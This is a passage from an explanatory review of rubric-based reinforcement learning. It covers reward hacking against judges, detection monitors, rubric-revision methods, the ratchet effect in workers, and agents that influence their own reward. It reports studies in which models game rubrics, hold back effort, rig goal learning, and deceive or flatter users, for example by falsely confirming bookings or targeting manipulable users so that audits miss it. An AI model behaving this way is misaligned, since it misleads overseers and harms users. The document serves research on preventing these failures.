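That preference comes from the second part of the study, in which the panel compared answers from the end of this run with answers from the original model. Judging with and without the rubric both gave a clear winner on 432 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 373 of these when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 355, or 82%, when it did not (the paper's text gives 78.4%).

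| Panel's rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. It's much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could mislead. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer answers made more claims and therefore more false ones, although the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how well an answer met the content criteria.

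These judges did have some criteria, though. Their instructions listed the qualities in the table and included a rule to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This put the trained model's long answers at a disadvantage. No doctors or patients took part in the comparison. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss because all three judges reported it.

A stronger training judge reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In medicine, overall quality dropped by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it dropped by 1.65 and 0.31. HealthBench didn't detect the problem in the medical run with the strong judge, probably because about three-quarters of its weight is also on criteria that reward answers for including certain things.

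The rubrics stayed fixed in all these runs, so the study shows how models game a fixed rubric but doesn't test whether revising the rubric would have stopped them. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults, or updating the rubric during training, as next steps. The script experiment by Tian and colleagues provides some support for the first idea, since replacement criteria that named flaws did better than ones that named good qualities.

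### Planting a flaw to see when a model finds it

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which flaws the judge has or when the model starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a flaw of their own. Their reward is

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

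where b is 1 if the answer has a particular feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature might be certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself or a fixed format. Since the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see when the bonus rises while the ordinary score stalls or falls. They date the start of gaming to the point where the bonus has clearly pulled the two scores apart and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

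When trained on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, learned to exploit the planted flaw in six of the eight combinations.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Gaming began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
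| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often good and bad answers had the feature in the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and 0.5 means its odds were half as high in good answers. The model found a flaw sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers, presumably because training reinforced the two together. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

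Once the model had found a flaw, the feature that exploited it usually became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The fixed format was the exception. Even when asked for it directly, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

Gaming also reduced the model's ability. Its HealthBench score was 42.8 before training. The score rose to 47.4 after training without a planted flaw, but fell to 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

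An overseer can only respond to an exploit she has noticed. Wang and colleagues built a program that reads the training logs, compares early and late answers, and estimates when gaming began. It has access to the total reward but not its two parts. The better of its two versions misjudged the starting point by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step on its own missed the gaming in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained gaming, these results don't show how often the program would raise a false alarm. The program also has no means of fixing the gaming it finds.

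Short experiments on revising criteria may miss gaming that starts late in training. The script experiment by Tian and colleagues lasted at most 132 steps, which may have been too few for a flaw like the preference for self-praise to show up, though steps aren't directly comparable between experiments.

### Attacking the rubric before training starts

One response is to look for exploits before the model being trained can find them. In RubricArmor, a method by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, language models attack and repair each rubric for up to seven rounds. An attacker writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while failing at the task. The attack succeeds only if the usual judge gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. Another model then rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one if the bad answer now loses marks and a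 reviewer agrees that the valid criteria remain.

Given pairs of answers where one was known to be better, rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, and 77.1% of the time after attack and repair. The strongest rival method for writing rubrics reached 74.0%.

Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an actual answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but weren't deliberately bad. So concrete bad answers that get full marks seem to be what helps. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one set of tests, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

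The researchers then trained three small models with the repaired rubrics, and these models came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with models trained on other automatically written rubrics. Both exceptions involved the same 7-billion-parameter model, on measures that didn't correct for length or style. That model came first when the measures were corrected. This suggests that repairing the rubrics reduced the reward for padding, but the evidence is indirect because the study didn't track gaming during training.

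RubricArmor's attacker also has to anticipate how a model will behave after hundreds of updates. It may well come up with an answer that places Paris in Asia, but training can produce a habit that nobody would have thought to try.

### Letting the model's errors drive the revision

Fan and Yoon instead revise the rubric during training to address what they call Vacuous Credit, where the judge credits a criterion even though the required content is entirely missing. To measure it, they had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion from each of 1,000 answers. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but these rates are very high for answers that should have failed the criterion.

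Their method, also called MetaRubric, has the judge score each criterion on three things: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. In the stent example, the judge might give satisfaction a 1, but the answer lacks the question about the patient's location, so the criterion earns 0. The method also lowers the reward for unsupported claims and padding anywhere in the answer, which covers some of what Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics left out.

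At the end of each stage of training, the program shifts weight toward the kinds of criteria that the model fails most often. Each group of criteria has an adjustment τ (tau), which changes by

τ ← τ + η × (group's failure rate − average failure rate)

and multiplies the weight by e^τ. Suppose the model fails one group 60% of the time, the average is 40%, and η, the step size, is 0.5. Then τ rises by 0.1 and the group's weight by about 10.5%. Limits on τ prevent a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one.

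A language model also rewrites ambiguous criteria based on recent answers. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location". The program accepts a rewrite only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers and a reviewer confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. This is a sensible guard against criteria drift, but it also means that rewriting can't add a missing requirement, only clarify an existing one.

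The table shows scores for the 4-billion-parameter models on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and on questions about dental X-rays.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Fixed rubric, GRPO | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Fixed rubric, Dr. GRPO | 13.28 | 25.72 |
| MetaRubric with the rubric frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
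| MetaRubric's final rubric, used from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Full MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |

Revising the rubric improved MetaRubric's scores by 3.17 points on the health questions and 4.40 on the X-rays. But with its rubric frozen, MetaRubric did worse than ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric, so part of that gain may only have offset harm from the method's other parts. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, came close to the full method without revising the rubric.

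On PubMedQA, where each question has a known answer of yes, no or maybe, the full method beat the best fixed-rubric alternative by 0.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. Fan and Yoon ran each version only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

A new model trained on the final rubric did hardly better than the original model, though it should have done well if revision had permanently removed the rubric's weaknesses. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions help because they match the errors the model is making at the time, and that criteria suited to the end of training may be less useful at the beginning. The rubric may also have become fitted to one learner, as happened with the hand-tuned rewards that Booth and colleagues studied.

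### Leaving criteria out at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric, such as half of its criteria, at every training step, without changing the wording of the rest. The same remaining criteria apply to every answer in a GRPO group, so the scores stay comparable. Because the removal doesn't depend on the learner's performance, dropout is a useful comparison for methods that adjust to that performance.

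Dropout should make it harder to gain from a shortcut that satisfies a single criterion. Suppose one answer beats the group average by 4 points on one criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four. With the full rubric, both lead by 4. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both lead by 2 on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The training signal is therefore noisier for the shortcut than for the broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition and haven't established that it explains their results.

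GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a stronger judge used as a check. The models were tested on questions from outside the training data. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for a model with 8 billion parameters. "Overclaimed" is the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects.

| Test and reward | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 | Overclaimed |
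|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, fixed rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, half dropped at random | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Medicine, weights follow current outputs | 31.0 | 27.0 | 42.2% |
| Science, fixed rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, half dropped at random | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 for the fixed rubric. Stopping the fixed-rubric run at its peak would have given a better model than the dropout run had produced by steps 400–600, but an overseer would need some way to recognise the peak.

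Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised the average by a further 1.5 points in science and 0.8 in medicine.

The third row of the table directly tests adjustment using POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the model's current outputs differ. It did worse than leaving the rubric alone. The researchers suspect that the criteria that separate the outputs are often the ones the model is learning to game, so extra weight speeds up the gaming. The same could happen with RLER, the method of Shao and colleagues, which uses a similar measure to decide which criteria to keep. But the POW3R result comes from one run of a simplified version, without the smoothing over time that its designers recommend.

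### Does revision close exploits or only move them?

Revising a rubric can close a particular exploit, for example by adding a penalty for copied passages. The errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found fall into a few stable groups, so an overseer could deal with many at once. The largest group is partial credit, and splitting every "A and B" criterion into two would remove much of the opportunity for it.

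Yet the same kind of judge has to apply the new criteria. If judges infer things that an answer doesn't say, they will do so with a revised criterion too, unless the new wording rules it out. Some flaws also lie outside the rubric. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the judge gives a bonus of 0.5 for self-praise whatever the criteria are. An overseer could add a criterion against self-praise, but the penalty would have to exceed 0.5 to outweigh the bonus, and any other hidden preference would need its own criterion.

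In such cases, it may be better to fix how responses are judged. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for questions about images in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. Where a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model only copies the value from the response, without seeing the correct answer, and a program compares the two. For the remaining criteria, the judge doesn't see the image, so it can't fill in details the response left out. In the researchers' audits, these steps reduced the mistaken credit that a model could exploit.

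Even if revising the criteria only replaces one exploit with another, it can be worthwhile if the new exploit is harder to find. The planted flaws took between 68 and 478 steps to find, and training may finish before the model finds a harder one. The overseer gains little if the next exploit is as easy to find as the last.

| Comparison | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or strong judge, fixed rubric (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Less gaming with the strong judge | Gaming tracked during training |
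| Fixed rubric or random dropout (Yang, Guo and colleagues) | Smaller decline with dropout | Gaming tracked during training |
| Fixed weights or weights that follow outputs (Yang, Guo and colleagues) | Worse with weights that follow outputs | Gaming tracked during training |
| Unrepaired or repaired rubric (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) | Better with repair before training | Test scores |
| Frozen or revised rubric (Fan and Yoon) | Better with revision during training | Test scores |

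None of the experiments both tracked gaming and rewrote criteria. Those that rewrote criteria relied mainly on test scores. Better scores are good evidence that revision can help, but they don't show whether it did so by closing exploits. Researchers could test this by comparing the exploitation rate in two otherwise identical runs, one with a fixed rubric and one with a rubric that a model or a person revises. If revision closes exploits, the rate should be lower across the whole revised rubric. If it only shifts exploitation to other criteria, the rate should fall on the rewritten criteria and rise on the others, including any new ones.

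## Can a learner gain by holding back or by influencing the overseer?

A model that games a rubric gets a higher score under the current criteria. If the overseer adjusts the criteria, a learner may also gain by influencing future criteria. It could perform below its ability to keep the standard low, or influence the overseer to reward something easier.

### How a rising target weakens effort

People can respond to a standard that rises with their performance by holding back effort, which is called the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes accounts of this that the sociologist Stanley Mathewson published in 1931. In one tyre factory, workers on piece rates (a fixed sum for each item) raised their earnings to $12 a day, and the company immediately cut the rate. The workers concluded that the company would never pay more than $7 a day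 for that work, so they took care not to produce more than that, though they could have.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed the problem for enterprises in planned economies, which had to weigh higher rewards now against more ambitious targets later. In a simple version, a factory manager earns a bonus of b for each unit above the target and loses b for each unit below it. After each period, the planner closes a share λ (lambda) of the gap between the target and what the factory produced:

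new target = old target + λ × (output − old target)

Suppose b is $10 and λ is 0.5. One extra unit earns the manager $10 now, but it raises the next target by half a unit, which costs her $5. Each new target keeps a share 1 − λ of the old one, so the increase shrinks to a quarter of a unit in the following period, then an eighth, and so on. In general, the target k periods later is higher by λ(1 − λ)ᵏ⁻¹. These increases add up to one unit, so the manager eventually loses the whole $10. She gains from the extra unit only because the losses come later.

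How much she gains depends on her discount factor δ (delta), which does for whole periods what γ did for single steps. The discounted losses are

bδλ + bδ²λ(1 − λ) + bδ³λ(1 − λ)² + … = bδλ/(1 − δ + δλ)

Subtracting this from b leaves an effective incentive of

b(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δλ)

With δ = 0.9, the losses are $4.50, $2.03, $0.91 and so on, for a total of $8.18. The manager keeps $1.82, about 18% of the bonus. If δ is 0, future targets don't matter to her and she keeps the full $10.

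| Discount factor δ | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 2% | 1% |

A slower adjustment helps, but not much if the manager is very patient. The effect on output depends on how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant. If the unpleasantness of effort rises with the square of output, output falls in proportion to the incentive, and a manager who would have produced 100 units for the full bonus produces 18.

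*The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* explains why firms often can't solve this problem by setting the right target at the start and leaving it alone. When a firm installs new equipment, neither the firm nor its workers know what a reasonable day's output is, so it makes sense to revise the standard as they find out. Time-and-motion studies can reduce the uncertainty beforehand, but they help less when workers get better with experience, as a learner in training is always expected to do.

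### Hiding ability in an experiment

The tyre workers also had private information, since their employer didn't know how much they could produce. Charness and colleagues studied this kind of private information in a laboratory game with 159 participants in France. A "firm" owns a food stand and rents it to a "worker", who keeps the earnings after paying the fee. One worker in three is highly able, but the firm can't tell which. The fee is always 15 in the first stage. The firm then sees what the worker produced and chooses a fee of 30 or 66 for the second stage, which is twice as long. A less able worker would lose money at 66, so the firm has reason to charge that fee only if it believes the worker is highly able.

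| Able worker's first-stage output | First-stage earnings | Second-stage fee | Second-stage earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | 66 | 34 | 69 |
| Low | 22.5 | 30 | 70 | 92.5 |

An able worker who holds back gives up 12.5 now and gains 36 later, as long as the firm concludes from the low output that the worker is less able. In the experiment, computers played the less able workers, whose best choices were obvious, and students played the able workers and the firms.

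When the game had only one stage, able workers in the version without competition chose high output 93% of the time. When a second stage followed, they chose it only 38% of the time in the first stage and 95% in the second, when their choice could no longer affect a later stage. Because the same people behaved so differently in the two situations, laziness or confusion can't explain the drop. However, four of the 14 able workers never held back and always chose high output.

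Two other versions of the game let the players change partners. One had twice as many firms as workers, and the other had twice as many workers as firms.

| | No competition | More firms | More workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able workers choosing high output in the first stage | 37.9% | 100% | 88.4% |
| Firms charging the high fee after high output | 92.5% | 30.0% | 93.8% |
| Firms charging the high fee after low output | 11.9% | 4.7% | 46.1% |

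Competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect in both versions, for different reasons. When firms were plentiful, each worker had two offers in the second stage. An able worker who had shown his ability still got at least one offer at the low fee in 174 of 180 cases, so he had little reason to hide it. When workers were plentiful, firms did exploit the able ones. But a worker who held back couldn't count on benefiting, because after low output firms offered the second-stage job to someone else in 37% of cases and often charged the high fee anyway. Charness and colleagues conclude more generally that it's pointless to pay to hide information from someone you probably won't deal with again.

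An agent in training usually has one overseer and can't leave her, and she usually keeps training the same agent. This arrangement is closest to the version without competition, where holding back worked best.

### Envelopes, and the practice that people miss

Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, had people do real work, whereas workers in that game chose between two numbers on a screen. Participants assembled fundraising letters for a university's alumni association in two ten-minute periods. The baseline group earned 20 cents per letter in both periods and finished an average of 34.6 letters per person in the first. In the other group, anyone who finished more than 29 letters in the first period earned only 10 cents per letter in the second.

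This gave most people a good reason to stop at 29 letters. A worker with the baseline group's average speed would have earned about $11.39 by working as fast as possible and $14.74 by stopping at 29 in the first period. The second group's average fell to 29.4 letters, and 71% finished 29 or fewer, compared with 24% in the baseline group. More than a third stopped at 28 or 29, but only one of the 42 people in the baseline group did.

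Cardella and Depew then applied the rule to teams of seven. The rate dropped for all seven if at least four exceeded 29 letters, so each person earned the most by working at full speed while the others held back. Output was about the same as in the baseline group. But when teams could talk for three minutes beforehand, 53% of members finished 29 or fewer. Median output fell clearly, from 34 letters to 29, while the fall in average output, to 31.7, was less certain (p = 0.093).

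These results are relevant to an overseer who trains many copies of an agent and sets one standard from their combined performance. A single copy would gain little by holding back, because its output would hardly affect the standard. This protection would disappear if the copies could coordinate or all followed the same policy.

Cardella and Depew found that restricting output in the first period also reduced productivity in the second, probably because people had practised less. People get faster at stuffing envelopes by doing it, and the baseline group's average rose from 34.6 letters in the first period to 44.7 in the second. The able worker's payoffs in the earlier game don't include this effect of lost practice. For an overseer trying to teach something, it may be worse than the lost output, because she gets a learner that is less able than it would have been as well as a standard that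 is too low.

### Why many workers don't hold back

In both experiments, the consequences of working hard were easy to see. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) tested a more realistic scheme in a large warehouse. Workers earned a bonus that depended on their speed relative to a target rate. For some of the 1,294 new employees, chosen at random, working faster now would make later targets harder. The researchers estimated that fully rational workers would have slowed down by at least 5.5%. The actual slowdown was 0.1%, which could easily have been chance. A second experiment with 1,447 workers lasted ten months and gave them more opportunity to learn from one another, but the slowdown was still only 1.0%.

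The workers did respond to money. Their effort rose by 12.5% when the company first added bonuses with fixed targets to the hourly wage. But most of them seem to have missed the connection between today's speed and tomorrow's target. Abeler and colleagues tested this by giving the same workforce an online task. When asked to describe the best strategy, 19% of workers mentioned the effect on future pay under a scheme like the warehouse's, compared with 44% under a simpler scheme. Those who recognised the effect online had also slowed down more in the warehouse. In the published version, Abeler and colleagues (2025) add that even a little opacity can change behaviour a lot, so workers may have to understand the scheme almost completely before they hold back as much as the theory predicts.

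Senior managers presumably understand how their targets work. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and found that companies raise managers' targets after a good year, but that the managers then tended to find the new target easier to meet than the old one. Matějka and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the higher targets discouraged these managers. If a high jumper improves by five centimetres and his coach raises the bar by two, he is still better off for having improved. The formula above assumes that the planner learns nothing from extra output except where to set the next target, and that meeting a higher target is just as hard as it was before.

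Other field evidence is mixed. Cardella and Depew mention a tree-planting firm where workers planted less during a trial period when low output could earn them a higher piece rate. They also mention a study of teachers whose bonuses depended on beating targets for their students' results. Those results fell in a way that fits the ratchet effect. Another study found little sign of the effect in farm contracts. People clearly can hold back when they see that it benefits them, but an adjusted standard doesn't by itself make them do it.

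### When would an artificial learner hold back?

The rats in Galbicka and colleagues' experiment didn't hold back either. They behaved like workers with a δ of 0, even though most of them got less food because the standard rose.

Most training of computer programs is similar in this respect. It consists of separate episodes, such as one attempt at a maze or one answer to a prompt, and the program updates its policy according to the rewards in those episodes. A discount factor of 0.99 may apply to the steps within an episode, but rewards in later episodes do not affect the update. For the ratchet effect, δ is the weight on rewards earned under the next standard, which is 0 here.

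Suppose a program plays the able worker in the food-stand game and is updated after each stage. The first update compares 35 for high output with 22.5 for low output, so it makes high output more likely. The second-stage fee doesn't enter the calculation. In GRPO, the group average follows the model's performance completely, like a target with λ = 1. A far-sighted worker with such a target would lose almost all incentive to improve, but a model trained with GRPO still learns, because an update doesn't reward it for keeping later groups' averages low.

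This protection can fail if the overseer raises her standard in the middle of an episode, because the later rewards then count. For example, a program that adds up a trainer's feedback over an hour-long session, with a discount factor near 1, can learn that starting slowly earns it praise for longer.

An outer training loop can also make future reward matter again. Developers often train many copies of a program with different settings, then keep the ones that did best. If they choose by total reward over both stages of the food-stand game, copies that happened to hold back have 92.5 points, and copies that worked hard from the beginning have 69. The selection favours the copies that held back, even if every update within a copy pushed toward high output. Unlike the warehouse workers, the copies don't need to understand the scheme or plan to hold back.

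Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated an effect of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In their test, an agent could give up some reward now to improve its situation at the next step. The learning algorithm was supposed to maximize only immediate reward, so the agent should have declined. With population-based training, an outer loop that repeatedly copies the best performers, agents sometimes learned to make the sacrifice. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden because it already existed under ordinary training, but that training gave the agents no way to respond to it.

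Their remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner doesn't inherit the situation its earlier actions created. This works for the same reason as the turnover of workers in the food-stand game. An overseer who adjusts a standard could do the equivalent by setting the standard for each copy of the learner from the performance of other copies, as long as the copies don't all change together. She could also choose between copies by their scores on a fixed test, where a copy that has held back gains nothing from the easier standard it faced in training.

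A language model might also hold back because it has worked out that it is in training and what will happen if it does well. In 2026, researchers trained language models to underperform during reinforcement learning, but that isn't evidence that ordinary training produces this behavior.

### Choosing whom to ask

Holding back changes the standard through the learner's own performance. A learner could also influence what the overseer decides to reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that start without knowing their goal and learn it from people while already pursuing it. Such an agent can influence the process that teaches it its goal.

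In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which it should be. The first answer is final. The child gets a reward of 10 for banking and 1 for medicine, so it does better if the answer is "banker". Whether the child can influence the answer depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | What asking can do | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
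| Mother says banker, father says doctor, and the child knows this | Choose the career | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Change the answer in a particular case, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Both say the same thing, and the child doesn't know what | Find out the answer | Uninfluenceable |

To define these terms, let h be a complete history of what the agent did and observed, and let P(R|h) be the probability that the agent ends up with reward function R after that history. If the agent follows policy π, the reward function it can expect to end up with is the weighted average

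Σ P(h|π) × P(R|h) × R

over all histories and all reward functions. The learning process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, from any point onward. Otherwise it is riggable. In the first row of the table, asking the mother gives "banker" and asking the father gives "doctor", so the process is riggable. In the second row, each question gives half of one and half of the other.

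Uninfluenceable learning has to meet a stricter condition. The right reward function must depend only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change:

P(R|h) = Σ P(R|μ) × P(μ|h)

Here μ is one possible environment, and the sum runs over all of them. The second row fails this test. In an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career would have to be banking with certainty, because the mother's answer establishes that, and also medicine with certainty, because the father's answer establishes that.

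An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can choose to swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it earns reward if its side loses. The process is unriggable because the chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps. But the agent has reason to swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

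### Losing by every standard at once

If the process is riggable, an agent may even choose an action that is worse by every standard it might end up with. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career is right.

| | If banking is right | If medicine is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point more than asking the mother under both candidate rewards. But the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child expects 9 from asking the mother and only 1 from asking the father. It asks the mother, giving up a point under either reward to get the easier reward.

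Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent maximising its expected reward never makes this kind of guaranteed sacrifice if the process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, the agent will make one under some relabelling of the reward functions. The problem in the example can therefore arise in any riggable process, but only with suitable rewards.

As a remedy, they examine defining the reward by what would have happened under some fixed course of action. They illustrate this with an agent that must pursue a goal written in an envelope. If the goal is what someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the goal itself. If the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope, but this won't change its goal.

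They tested this on a small grid. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west, the mother two steps east, and every step carries a penalty of 0.1. An ordinary agent takes its goal from the first parent it visits, and if it visits neither, it counts each career as half right. For the counterfactual agent, the right career is always the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her. The table gives both agents' scores, measured by the mother's answer.

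| What the agents know | What the ordinary agent does | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both say the same, but not known which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

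The ordinary agent in the first row walks to the mother for an answer it already has, because the answer counts only once the agent hears it. The second row is more worrying. The agent there can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it scores highest by its own estimate if it never asks. It credits itself with 4.9 points, which is half of the 10 points for the money minus the penalty for one step. An overseer reading that number would think the agent was doing well.

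These experiments use tiny simulated worlds, and each agent trains on a reward that already includes the effect of its questions. They show which behaviour such a reward favours, but not how often a real system would find that behaviour. Still, the conditions that make a process riggable are common. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, and that avoiding this means rigorously defining many things in advance. These include what counts as asking and what counts as a parent.

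That is a serious drawback for an overseer who adjusts rewards, because she can't be immune to the agent's influence and still respond to everything it does. The editor added a rule about naming sources because she had read her program's summaries, and a different program might have led her to different rules. To make her criteria uninfluenceable, she would have to use only the rules she would have written after reading some other program's work. She can approximate this by asking an editor who has read different summaries, which also checks for criteria drift. But then nobody would write a rule against a fault that only her own program has.

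### Training on approval

An agent that influences its future criteria faces the same obstacle as one that holds back, because an ordinary update doesn't count rewards from later episodes. But influencing the present judgement can pay off immediately. If a user rates an answer as soon as she has read it, an answer that misleads or flatters her into a higher rating is rewarded in the same update, so the model can learn to mislead or flatter without foresight.

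OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in trials where users compared versions, although some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off. Because the update changed several things, we can't tell from it how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

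In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues isolated the effect of approval by training language models on the ratings of simulated users in situations such as booking travel and asking for personal advice. The models reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation or deception, such as assuring a user that a booking had gone through when it had failed. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, models learned to recognise them and treated everyone else properly, so someone checking a random sample of conversations would find hardly anything wrong.

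A model would learn to treat users differently because doing so can earn more reward. Suppose a flattering lie gains a point with 2 users in 100 and loses a point with the other 98. Telling it to everyone would lose 96 points overall, but telling it only to those two would gain 2. Training will teach the model to target them if anything in the conversation identifies them. Williams and colleagues also tried further safety training and a second model that screened out bad answers. These measures helped in some situations but backfired in others, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

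Their users were language models instructed to react in certain ways, and real people may be easier or harder to manipulate. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied real people. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Nobody trained a model on these ratings, but training on ratings like these would teach a model to flatter.

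A 2024 experiment shows that people can also approve of wrong answers without being flattered. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with a standard method based on human approval, then had people judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. They had only three to ten minutes for each answer and would surely have caught more errors with longer, but users who click a thumbs-up have usually spent less time than that.
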